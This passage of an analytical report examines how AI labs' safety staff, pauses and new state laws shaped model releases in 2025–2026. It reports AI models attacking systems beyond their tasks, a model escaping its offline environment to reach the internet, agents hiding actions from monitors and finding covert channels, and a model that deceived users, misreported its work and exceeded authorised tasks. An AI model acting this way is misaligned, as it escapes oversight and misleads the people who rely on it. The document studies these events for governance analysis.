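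The framework thus required OpenAI to wait for safeguards, but let the company decide when they were good enough. OpenAI's evidence was mixed. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI added other layers of protection.

OpenAI also set traps to see whether the models would attack surrounding systems when their assigned task was very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety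 concerns*. The Next Web put the rates at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the tests differed and customers use Astra with the classifiers on. But they show how much a release can depend on which tests a company chooses. The institute's findings became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch.

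### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, soon after OpenAI introduced its new rules, a research model escaped its offline training environment by exploiting a mistake in the system that looks up internet addresses, and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitors alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but stopping the run took about another two and a half hours. The published accounts don't give the alert's priority, but if it was the highest, the teams took far longer than the 30-minute standard allowed.

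OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October but didn't tell the public until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the length of the pause at 11 days.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to attack its research systems. The agents found flaws in almost all of the few services that still had outside connections for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also discovered hidden ways to communicate with each other. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. The company now trains these models on a stored copy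 of the web, without live internet access, and has set aside substantial computing power for more such attacks.

The pause therefore led to real repairs, but outsiders have little basis for judging whether 11 days were enough. The day before OpenAI's announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

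### The release OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October as part of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks users had authorised without asking permission.

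Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users about its work. The model had improved at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that and the other two behaviors. A model that keeps trying after its first approach fails is more useful, but it also has more chances to try something nobody approved.

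These faults fall largely outside the categories of danger that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so OpenAI couldn't have relied on a threshold alone to catch them. But after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to let deception and unreliability block a launch. GPT-6.1 Astra appears to be the first major model to which it has publicly applied that rule.

Circumstances made the decision to cancel easier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, and sales had surged, so it still had a strong product. The September pause was still in effect, though a different model had caused the incident that led to it. OpenAI was also facing public scrutiny over its agents' break-ins, and another scandal might have cost more than the release would have earned. But the tests were internal, so OpenAI could probably have launched the model without anyone outside learning of the results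 until customers noticed the faults. The safety team's findings therefore probably played a large part in the cancellation.

The published accounts don't identify who made the final decision to scrap Astra 6.1. Jain explained the decision publicly, but this doesn't show that a safety executive could have imposed it on Altman. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for a seemingly unilateral choice, but objects that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI could have decided differently without outside approval.

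Nobody has published an estimate of what the cancellation cost. OpenAI's revenue shortfall at the end of November was equivalent to around $12 billion a year, though people familiar with the matter mainly blamed the later GPT-6.2. If the lack of an October launch caused a tenth of that shortfall, it cost OpenAI more than $1 billion a year in sales, far more than the cost of the computing it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

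When OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) on 18 November, it was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper describes a process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. The company also uses safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

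Earlier reviews should help safety staff by letting them object before executives have announced a date or planned a launch. But OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so it didn't commit to involving either in every decision.

At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training by six weeks and paused general releases. The delay was unusual because, according to Amodei, no particular risk prompted it. Most of the earlier stops followed a worrying test or a break-in.

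### What set off each stop, and who decided

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make deployment decisions, so the table lists them as the decision-makers for the company's releases.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Length and outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Inconclusive tests | Anthropic's two decision-makers | Released with ASL-3 protections |
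| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | More safety checks wanted | Altman announced it | Released within a month |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, April and June 2026 | Presumably hacking ability | Anthropic's two decision-makers | Access for selected users only |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Government's security concern | US government | Fable 5.1 available by 1 September |
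| OpenAI's training, July and August 2026 | Hugging Face attack | OpenAI names nobody | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations and training environments, summer 2026 | Break-ins during tests | Presumably executives | Several weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Tests could not rule out Critical ability | OpenAI names nobody | Released with limits in under four weeks |
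| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | A model reached the internet | OpenAI names nobody | Resumed offline after 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment tests | Not identified, though Jain explained it | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic's training and releases, November 2026 | None given beyond caution | Announced with an essay by Amodei | Training delayed by six weeks |

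The incidents stopped training quickly, but they provide little evidence about a safety team's influence. OpenAI's agents had compromised its own research systems as well as Hugging Face, and almost any company would shut down part of its network after a break-in. OpenAI also had a legal reason to stop, since another attack on an outsider could have led to lawsuits and action by regulators. In September 2026, OpenAI presented the summer pause as proof that it would slow down when it found an unacceptable risk, though the pause was also an ordinary response to a security failure.

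Test results are better evidence, because a company can ignore them without immediate consequences. They led to safeguards for Opus 4, a delay and restrictions for GPT-6 Astra, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. In the first two cases, a written framework specified what executives should do with an uncertain result. In all three, safety staff had finished their tests before the launch and measured something the company already counted as a reason to act. The staff who felt the 2025 GPT-4o update was "slightly off" had no rule that counted their impression as a reason to act.

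A shortage of computing could also lead a company to restrict a model, because limiting a model that needs a lot of computing to a few partners leaves more capacity for everyone else. This may have been a side benefit of the limits on Mythos, but nothing in these accounts shows that it was the reason. OpenAI's new safeguards used more computing, through constant monitoring and simulated attacks. Its pauses freed machines for a time, and the company could use them for other research or for customers, so it lost less by pausing than it might appear.

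It is harder to tell who made these decisions than what prompted them. OpenAI's three main posts about the August events describe what "we" concluded, without naming an executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the Foundation's committee. Kolter testified in May that the committee had twice requested a delay, so it may have been involved in these decisions too. The accounts of Anthropic's cases don't attribute any of the decisions to the Trust. Safety staff probably supplied the evidence in most cases and executives acted on it. This gives safety staff real influence, but only while executives are willing to listen to them.

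### Google and Meta

Google and Meta also publish safety frameworks, but neither is a public-benefit corporation. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's speed. A month later, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September and restricted access to it at first, according to Business Today.

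These two cases show that a company doesn't need public-benefit status to hold back a model. Google's restricted launch also resembles how Anthropic handled Mythos and OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra, though the three companies have very different structures.

The comparison can't show that public-benefit status has no effect. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed more pauses than Google and Meta, but they have also disclosed serious break-ins by their own models, which gave them more reason to stop. They may publish more about their decisions, too. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a delay of the same length should cost them a smaller share of their income than it would cost Anthropic or OpenAI.

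OpenAI doesn't mention its status as a public-benefit corporation in any of its three August and September posts. Its stated reasons refer to the Preparedness Framework, security and, in one case, the company's mission. OpenAI had that mission long before it became a public-benefit corporation, including during the rushed launches of 2023 and 2024.

Public-benefit status might explain Anthropic's November delay better than it explains the other cases, because no incident prompted the delay and the company had recently sold shares to the public. Its directors could defend the lost revenue by citing the public benefit in its charter. But investors could not have voted those directors out anyway, because the founders and the Trust control the elections. Shares with extra votes give similar protection to Zuckerberg at Meta and to Google's founders at its parent company, Alphabet. The people in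 control of any of these companies could delay a release for six weeks even if stockholders objected.

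## What the departures of safety staff show, and what they do not

More than a dozen people who worked on safety have left OpenAI since 2024. Anthropic has had fewer public departures. Outsiders learn much of what they know about both companies from people who leave, but resignations are easy to misread. A 2024 count of departures from OpenAI is good evidence that the company lost the confidence of many of its long-term safety researchers. It is weaker evidence about whether safety teams can constrain releases, because most of those who left complained about research priorities or the race among AI companies, and seldom mentioned a particular model.

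### The Superalignment team and its 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (research on making AI do what people intend). OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

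OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, and that computing power kept growing. OpenAI also wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could arguably have counted work done elsewhere in the company. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said nobody had ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% of the July 2023 total each year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

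Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI's leaders also routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%. The team existed for about ten months, and if OpenAI had spread the 20% evenly over the period of its promise, the team would have received a little over 4% in that time. If the 1–2% and the 20% are shares of the same total, the team got less than half that amount. OpenAI could still have kept its promise by catching up later, but it dissolved the team in May 2024.

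Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after the failed dismissal of Altman. According to Kahn's sources, he was the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over computing resources. Five of the sources said the team's shortage of computing got worse after the dismissal, while one said the team had faced it from the start. Either way, the team depended on Sutskever because the computing pledge had no agreed measure and nobody outside management could enforce it.

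Sutskever and Leike announced their departures within days of each other in May 2024, but gave very different accounts of the company. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. Sutskever expected OpenAI to make AGI "both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). An outsider who read only one statement would have misjudged the other man's view of the company. OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained on the team.

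Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and wanted to put more effort into testing models under development, and less into theories about future ones. Altman later said his "vibes" were out of step with much traditional thinking on AI safety, in a New Yorker interview that Tech Brew summarised. This was partly a disagreement about what safety work should be. People who test the next model have more to do with its release than people who study superintelligence, so the change might have given safety staff more say over launches. However, OpenAI squeezed its GPT-4o tests into a week that same spring, which suggests testers weren't getting everything they needed either.

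### Kokotajlo's count

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". That August, he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained. This is the only public estimate of how many had left. Goldman named eight of them, in addition to Sutskever and Leike.

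A loss of 14 of 30 people is far more than ordinary turnover would explain. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's hires were still at the company two years after joining. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months. Kokotajlo's figure is a former employee's estimate, and he decided who counted as AGI safety staff. But even if the true loss was half as large, the group would still have shrunk nearly twice as fast as expected.

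The count is less informative about why people left. Kokotajlo thought they were "sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, but he said he couldn't speak for all of them. The co-founder John Schulman, one of those Goldman named, went to Anthropic because he wanted to concentrate on alignment research and do more hands-on technical work. He said publicly that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving.

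Leike had also joined Anthropic, where he continued similar work. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. Some of the people who left OpenAI therefore had an attractive alternative as well as a grievance. Their moves shifted safety expertise from OpenAI's releases to Anthropic's, so the industry as a whole didn't lose it.

OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". It still had staff working on the safety of its current products, and some former Superalignment researchers had continued similar projects in other teams. Several prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought that concern about AI wiping out humanity was overblown. If they are right, the departures matter less to the public, though OpenAI would still have fewer people inside to argue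 for caution.

### Later exits from OpenAI

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October 2024, and the company dissolved his team. He wrote in a public farewell that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading developer, nor the world was ready for AGI. He also wanted more freedom to publish. Fortune (2025) reported in January that Steven Adler, a safety researcher who called the race towards AGI a risky gamble, had also left. Both men described the whole industry, so their statements can't show that OpenAI treated its safety staff worse than its competitors did.

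In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the change, and Saachi Jain replaced him temporarily. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. Someone responsible for research progress may be slower to approve a test that delays it.

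Yet OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than three months after this apparent defeat for safety staff, and that cancellation is its clearest case of holding back a profitable model. The dissolution or merger of a safety team therefore does not reliably predict how a company will respond to its next test result.

Shortly after the cancellation, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). According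 to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he denied leaking anything and wrote on X that he thought OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It added, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." The full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, doesn't specify what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. OpenAI has good reasons to control what leaves the company, since a leaked description of its systems could help an attacker. But Korbak had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor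 its agents' reasoning, and colleagues who knew this might reasonably hesitate to raise a similar concern.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major launches, resigned later in October. His complaint had more to do with releases than most departing staff's. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The company answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it has to. It was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra at the time, which supports its answer, but Robinson knew about that decision when he resigned.

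### Two departures from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards against misuse, left in February 2026. In a farewell letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason for leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out. The letter is worth taking seriously because Sharma's role meant he would have seen any disputes over safeguards. But readers can't tell whether he meant a release, a research decision or something outside the company.

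Jacob Coxon's resignation that September drew far more attention, although he wasn't on a safety team. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger better than OpenAI's but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly.

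Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested (become his to keep), according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. They would have vested around the time Anthropic went public, so he probably gave up a good deal of money, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. This is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't make his prediction more accurate. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, so his resignation reflects his worry that it would have to "cut corners" in future rather than a complaint about past releases.

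Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best, and he stayed. So a low departure rate at Anthropic wouldn't show that its staff think its models are safe, since they might stay only because they trust the company more than its rivals or want to keep influencing it.

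### What a count of departures can establish

An outsider who uses departures as evidence has to ask how many people would have left anyway. Suppose a company has 50 safety staff and 10 leave in a given year. Suppose also that an average of 5 leave each year for better pay, family reasons or a change of work when executives take their advice seriously, and that the average rises to 10 when executives ignore it. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published the real ones.

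If people leave independently and the average number of departures is a known value λ, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k departures as e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. Ten departures have a chance of about 1.8% at the company that heeds its staff and 12.5% at the one that doesn't. Seeing ten departures therefore favours the explanation that the company doesn't heed its staff by about 7 to 1.

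How much this evidence should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. Someone who considered the two explanations equally likely should now be about 87% confident that executives ignore the safety team, while someone who started at 20% should rise to about 63%. The result is also sensitive to small counting errors. With seven departures instead of ten, the evidence would slightly favour the explanation that executives heed the team.

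Outsiders almost never have the full count of departures, because they see only those that people announce or reporters discover. Suppose 4 of the 10 people who left speak publicly. The table shows how the odds change with what the outsider sees and assumes.

| What the outsider sees | Expected if executives heed staff | Expected if they don't | What the evidence favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
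| All 10 departures | 5 | 10 | Ignored staff, 7 to 1 |
| 4 public departures, wrongly treated as the full count | 5 | 10 | Heeded staff, 9 to 1 |
| 4 public departures, when 40% of leavers at either company speak | 2 | 4 | Ignored staff, 2 to 1 |
| 4 public departures, when 40% speak at the first company and 20% at the second | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| All 10 departures, in a year when 5 extra people leave either company after their shares vest | 10 | 15 | Heeded staff, 2.6 to 1 |

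The fourth row shows the effect of an exit agreement that puts departing employees' shares at risk if they criticise the company, as OpenAI's did until 2024. Fewer of them will speak out, so a company that treats its staff badly but silences half of those who would have complained can look exactly like one that treats them well. Kahn's sources on the Superalignment team insisted on anonymity partly because they feared losing vested shares.

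Vesting also affects when people leave. An unhappy researcher may wait months for shares to vest, then leave at the same time as colleagues who are rich enough to stop working. Anthropic's staff have been able to sell some of their shares since the listing in November 2026. If departures from its safety team rise in 2027, the listing will be an obvious explanation, and the rise will be weak evidence of a dispute over safety. Offers from competitors also make departures weaker evidence, since a company with a respected safety team will lose more people to recruiters.

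The publicity a departure gets depends on who leaves as well as on the complaint. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the following evening, while most of the people on Goldman's list attracted little notice. Coxon at first intended only to leave, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, and might never have entered the public count. Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, though he said speaking out was entirely his own decision. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that some critics have claimed such resignations are part of a coordinated campaign for government intervention, and that the people they accuse deny it.

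The Poisson calculation also assumes that each person decides independently whether to leave. But a researcher is more likely to resign if their manager and closest colleagues have just done so. If one quarrel drives out eight people, their departures are closer to one piece of evidence than eight. Kokotajlo thought the 2024 departures weren't coordinated, but many of the people who left had reacted to the same events, including the failed dismissal of Altman.

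Even after these corrections, the OpenAI figures for 2024 remain striking, because Kokotajlo gave a rough total as well as the number who left. No comparable figures exist for Anthropic. Counting Sharma and ignoring everyone who left quietly would make Anthropic look better than the evidence allows, and adding Coxon to its safety departures would make it look worse. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could assess the departures much better than an outsider if they asked for complete lists and interviewed the people leaving.

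### Whether to leave or stay

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes the choice these researchers face. People who are unhappy with an organisation can object and try to change it ("voice") or leave ("exit"). When the people who care most about a problem leave first, exit weakens voice, because the organisation loses the critics who would have pressed hardest for a remedy.

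Resigning is an especially awkward way for a safety researcher to protest because it may make a release easier. Losing a customer reduces revenue and gives the company a reason to improve, whereas losing a researcher who keeps asking for another week of tests deprives executives of some expertise but may let them release the model sooner. The resignation warns outsiders, but the next safety report to executives will lack that researcher's objection. A replacement might object just as firmly, but someone who has seen a predecessor give up will probably object less often.

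A threat to leave can be more powerful than leaving if enough people make it. The employees' letter of November 2023 helped bring Altman back because nearly the whole company had signed. A safety team is a small part of the workforce, and executives could survive its departure with some damage to the company's reputation. The team would have more leverage if the engineers who train the models joined it. Coxon's resignation is therefore more interesting than a count of safety staff would suggest, because his work helped drive the race.

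With the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, staff tried to use their voice collectively. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so a signature is weaker evidence of how strongly a person feels. But the signers can keep their jobs and their access to the models, and no single person has to take the blame. Dario Amodei used almost the same phrase in the title of his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. This doesn't show that the letter persuaded him, because OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's own break-ins had also become public by then. A letter about the pace of the field does little to help a tester who wants to delay one model next week.

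When Leike left OpenAI, he told the remaining employees that they could bring about the cultural change the company needed, and ended, "I am counting on you." This was a case for staying, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports it. Employees had to measure the model's deception, report that the model fell short and defend the result. Nobody outside the company could have done this because the tests were internal. If everyone who doubted OpenAI's caution had left in 2024, the company might not have had those results.

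The main argument against staying is that the work can leave no time to change anything. Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental shift in OpenAI's thinking, but found it nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He concluded that companies also need outside pressure. Kokotajlo, who wished he had left earlier, worried that staying gradually changes people's views. He told Goldman that people judge which views are reasonable by the majority around them and their own incentives, so it wasn't surprising that companies concluded it would be good for humanity if they won the race.

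Whether a researcher should resign over a release probably depends on whether they can reach someone with the power to stop it. A tester who can take a result to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, or to a director elected by Anthropic's trustees, should usually do that before resigning. A researcher whose executives control every route to those people gives up less by leaving. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter of 8 October to the committee, among others, but OpenAI had dismissed them by then. The committee could still question them about what they had seen, but they could no longer run tests or show it the model's latest behaviour.

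## Laws and outside checks that could give internal safety staff more power

A safety researcher who objects to a release usually has to persuade executives that the danger justifies a delay. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a researcher who can show that a release would break the framework can also tell executives that it would break the law. This helps only if the framework contains a definite requirement, and the maximum state fine is less than an hour of either company's revenue. Legal protection for employees who report problems may matter more, though it covers few employees and protects only reports made to very few people.

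### Exit agreements and silence

Until 2024, former OpenAI employees could lose a lot of money for criticising the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise.

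Anthropic had used such clauses too, apparently on a smaller scale. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained them and said the company was removing them. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signers objected that broad secrecy terms kept them from speaking openly about the dangers they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks these employees feared weren't illegal. The signers asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent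 organisation, and to accept public disclosure if those routes failed.

Anthropic's staff can now report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously through an internal channel, and OpenAI's framework directs staff to its Raising Concerns Policy. But both companies still have confidentiality rules. A former OpenAI employee can call the company reckless without losing their shares, but may face legal action for publishing the test result behind that criticism. Current staff can lose their jobs for such a disclosure, and OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

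### California's binding frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evade control.

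Suppose a company's framework requires outside experts to test a model's biological abilities before release, and the experts need ten more days. Executives could once have waived the requirement as a business decision. Waiving it would now break the law, so someone would have to ask the company's lawyers, which would leave a record. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by release day and state how much outsiders were involved. Executives who skipped the test would have to disclose this or mislead the public, and a materially misleading statement is a separate violation unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

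In 2024, customers used GPT-4o for twelve weeks before OpenAI published its safety report. If SB 53's publication deadline had applied to that launch, OpenAI would have had to finish at least a summary before release, which would have given testers a legal reason to ask for more time.

SB 53 still lets executives change the framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to narrow a security requirement eight days before it had to comply would probably have been lawful under this rule, since it published its reasons. The frameworks also give executives discretion. OpenAI's leadership can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, so a release it approves after following every step complies with the framework even if the safety team objects.

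A binding framework also gives companies a reason to promise less, for example by writing "may consider" instead of "must". Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its firmer pledge to pause. It gave other reasons, and no public evidence connects the change to the law.

### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53's special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Most safety testers should qualify, but an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the changes included removing contractors and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

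Covered employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. They can then go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists and outside evaluators, so a researcher fired for talking to METR would have trouble relying on this protection.

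The law favors employees more once a case reaches court. They need only show that retaliation probably contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and the company can't suspend it by appealing.

This would help in disputes like one that Sayidali and colleagues describe. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for misconduct towards a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, so the burden of proof could decide such a case. But SB 53 might not have covered her, because child safety in a consumer product is unlikely to meet the law's definition of catastrophic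 risk.

Staff outside the covered group can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report legal violations. Before 2026, a company that broke its safety framework was usually violating only its own policy. Under SB 53, it also violates state law, so any employee who reports the breach to the authorities has a much better claim to protection. This change does little for an engineer who trains models unless the framework forbids what the company is doing.

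SB 53 also requires large developers to accept anonymous reports from covered employees, update those who report every month on any investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors don't receive reports that accuse them. A quarterly report may reach directors after a model is on sale, so a tester who wants to stop next week's launch would still have to contact the directors directly.

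### Reports to the state

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also send the office a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. These summaries cover a stage that customers never see, when safety staff may be arguing over a model that the company's engineers already use.

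The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone is killed or injured, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

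The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not fit the law's definition of a reportable incident. It caused no known injuries, and the reported damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes. The exception for deliberate tests of deception probably wouldn't apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking, but lawyers could dispute whether the rest of the definition was met. Outsiders can't check what OpenAI filed, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

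### New York and Illinois

New York nearly regulated the release decision. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A researcher could have cited that ban to oppose a release even when executives had followed the company's framework. But the governor had agreed with lawmakers to amend the act, and the version she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban. It also removed a yearly independent audit and the act's protection for employees, contractors and officers who report safety concerns.

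The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As in California, a company must follow its published framework. Companies must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can write further rules, and it could become stricter than the statute suggests because financial regulators are used to demanding documents from reluctant companies.

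Illinois restored the audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act takes effect in January 2027 but the audit requirement starts a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with its rules on frameworks and disclosure. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30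 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

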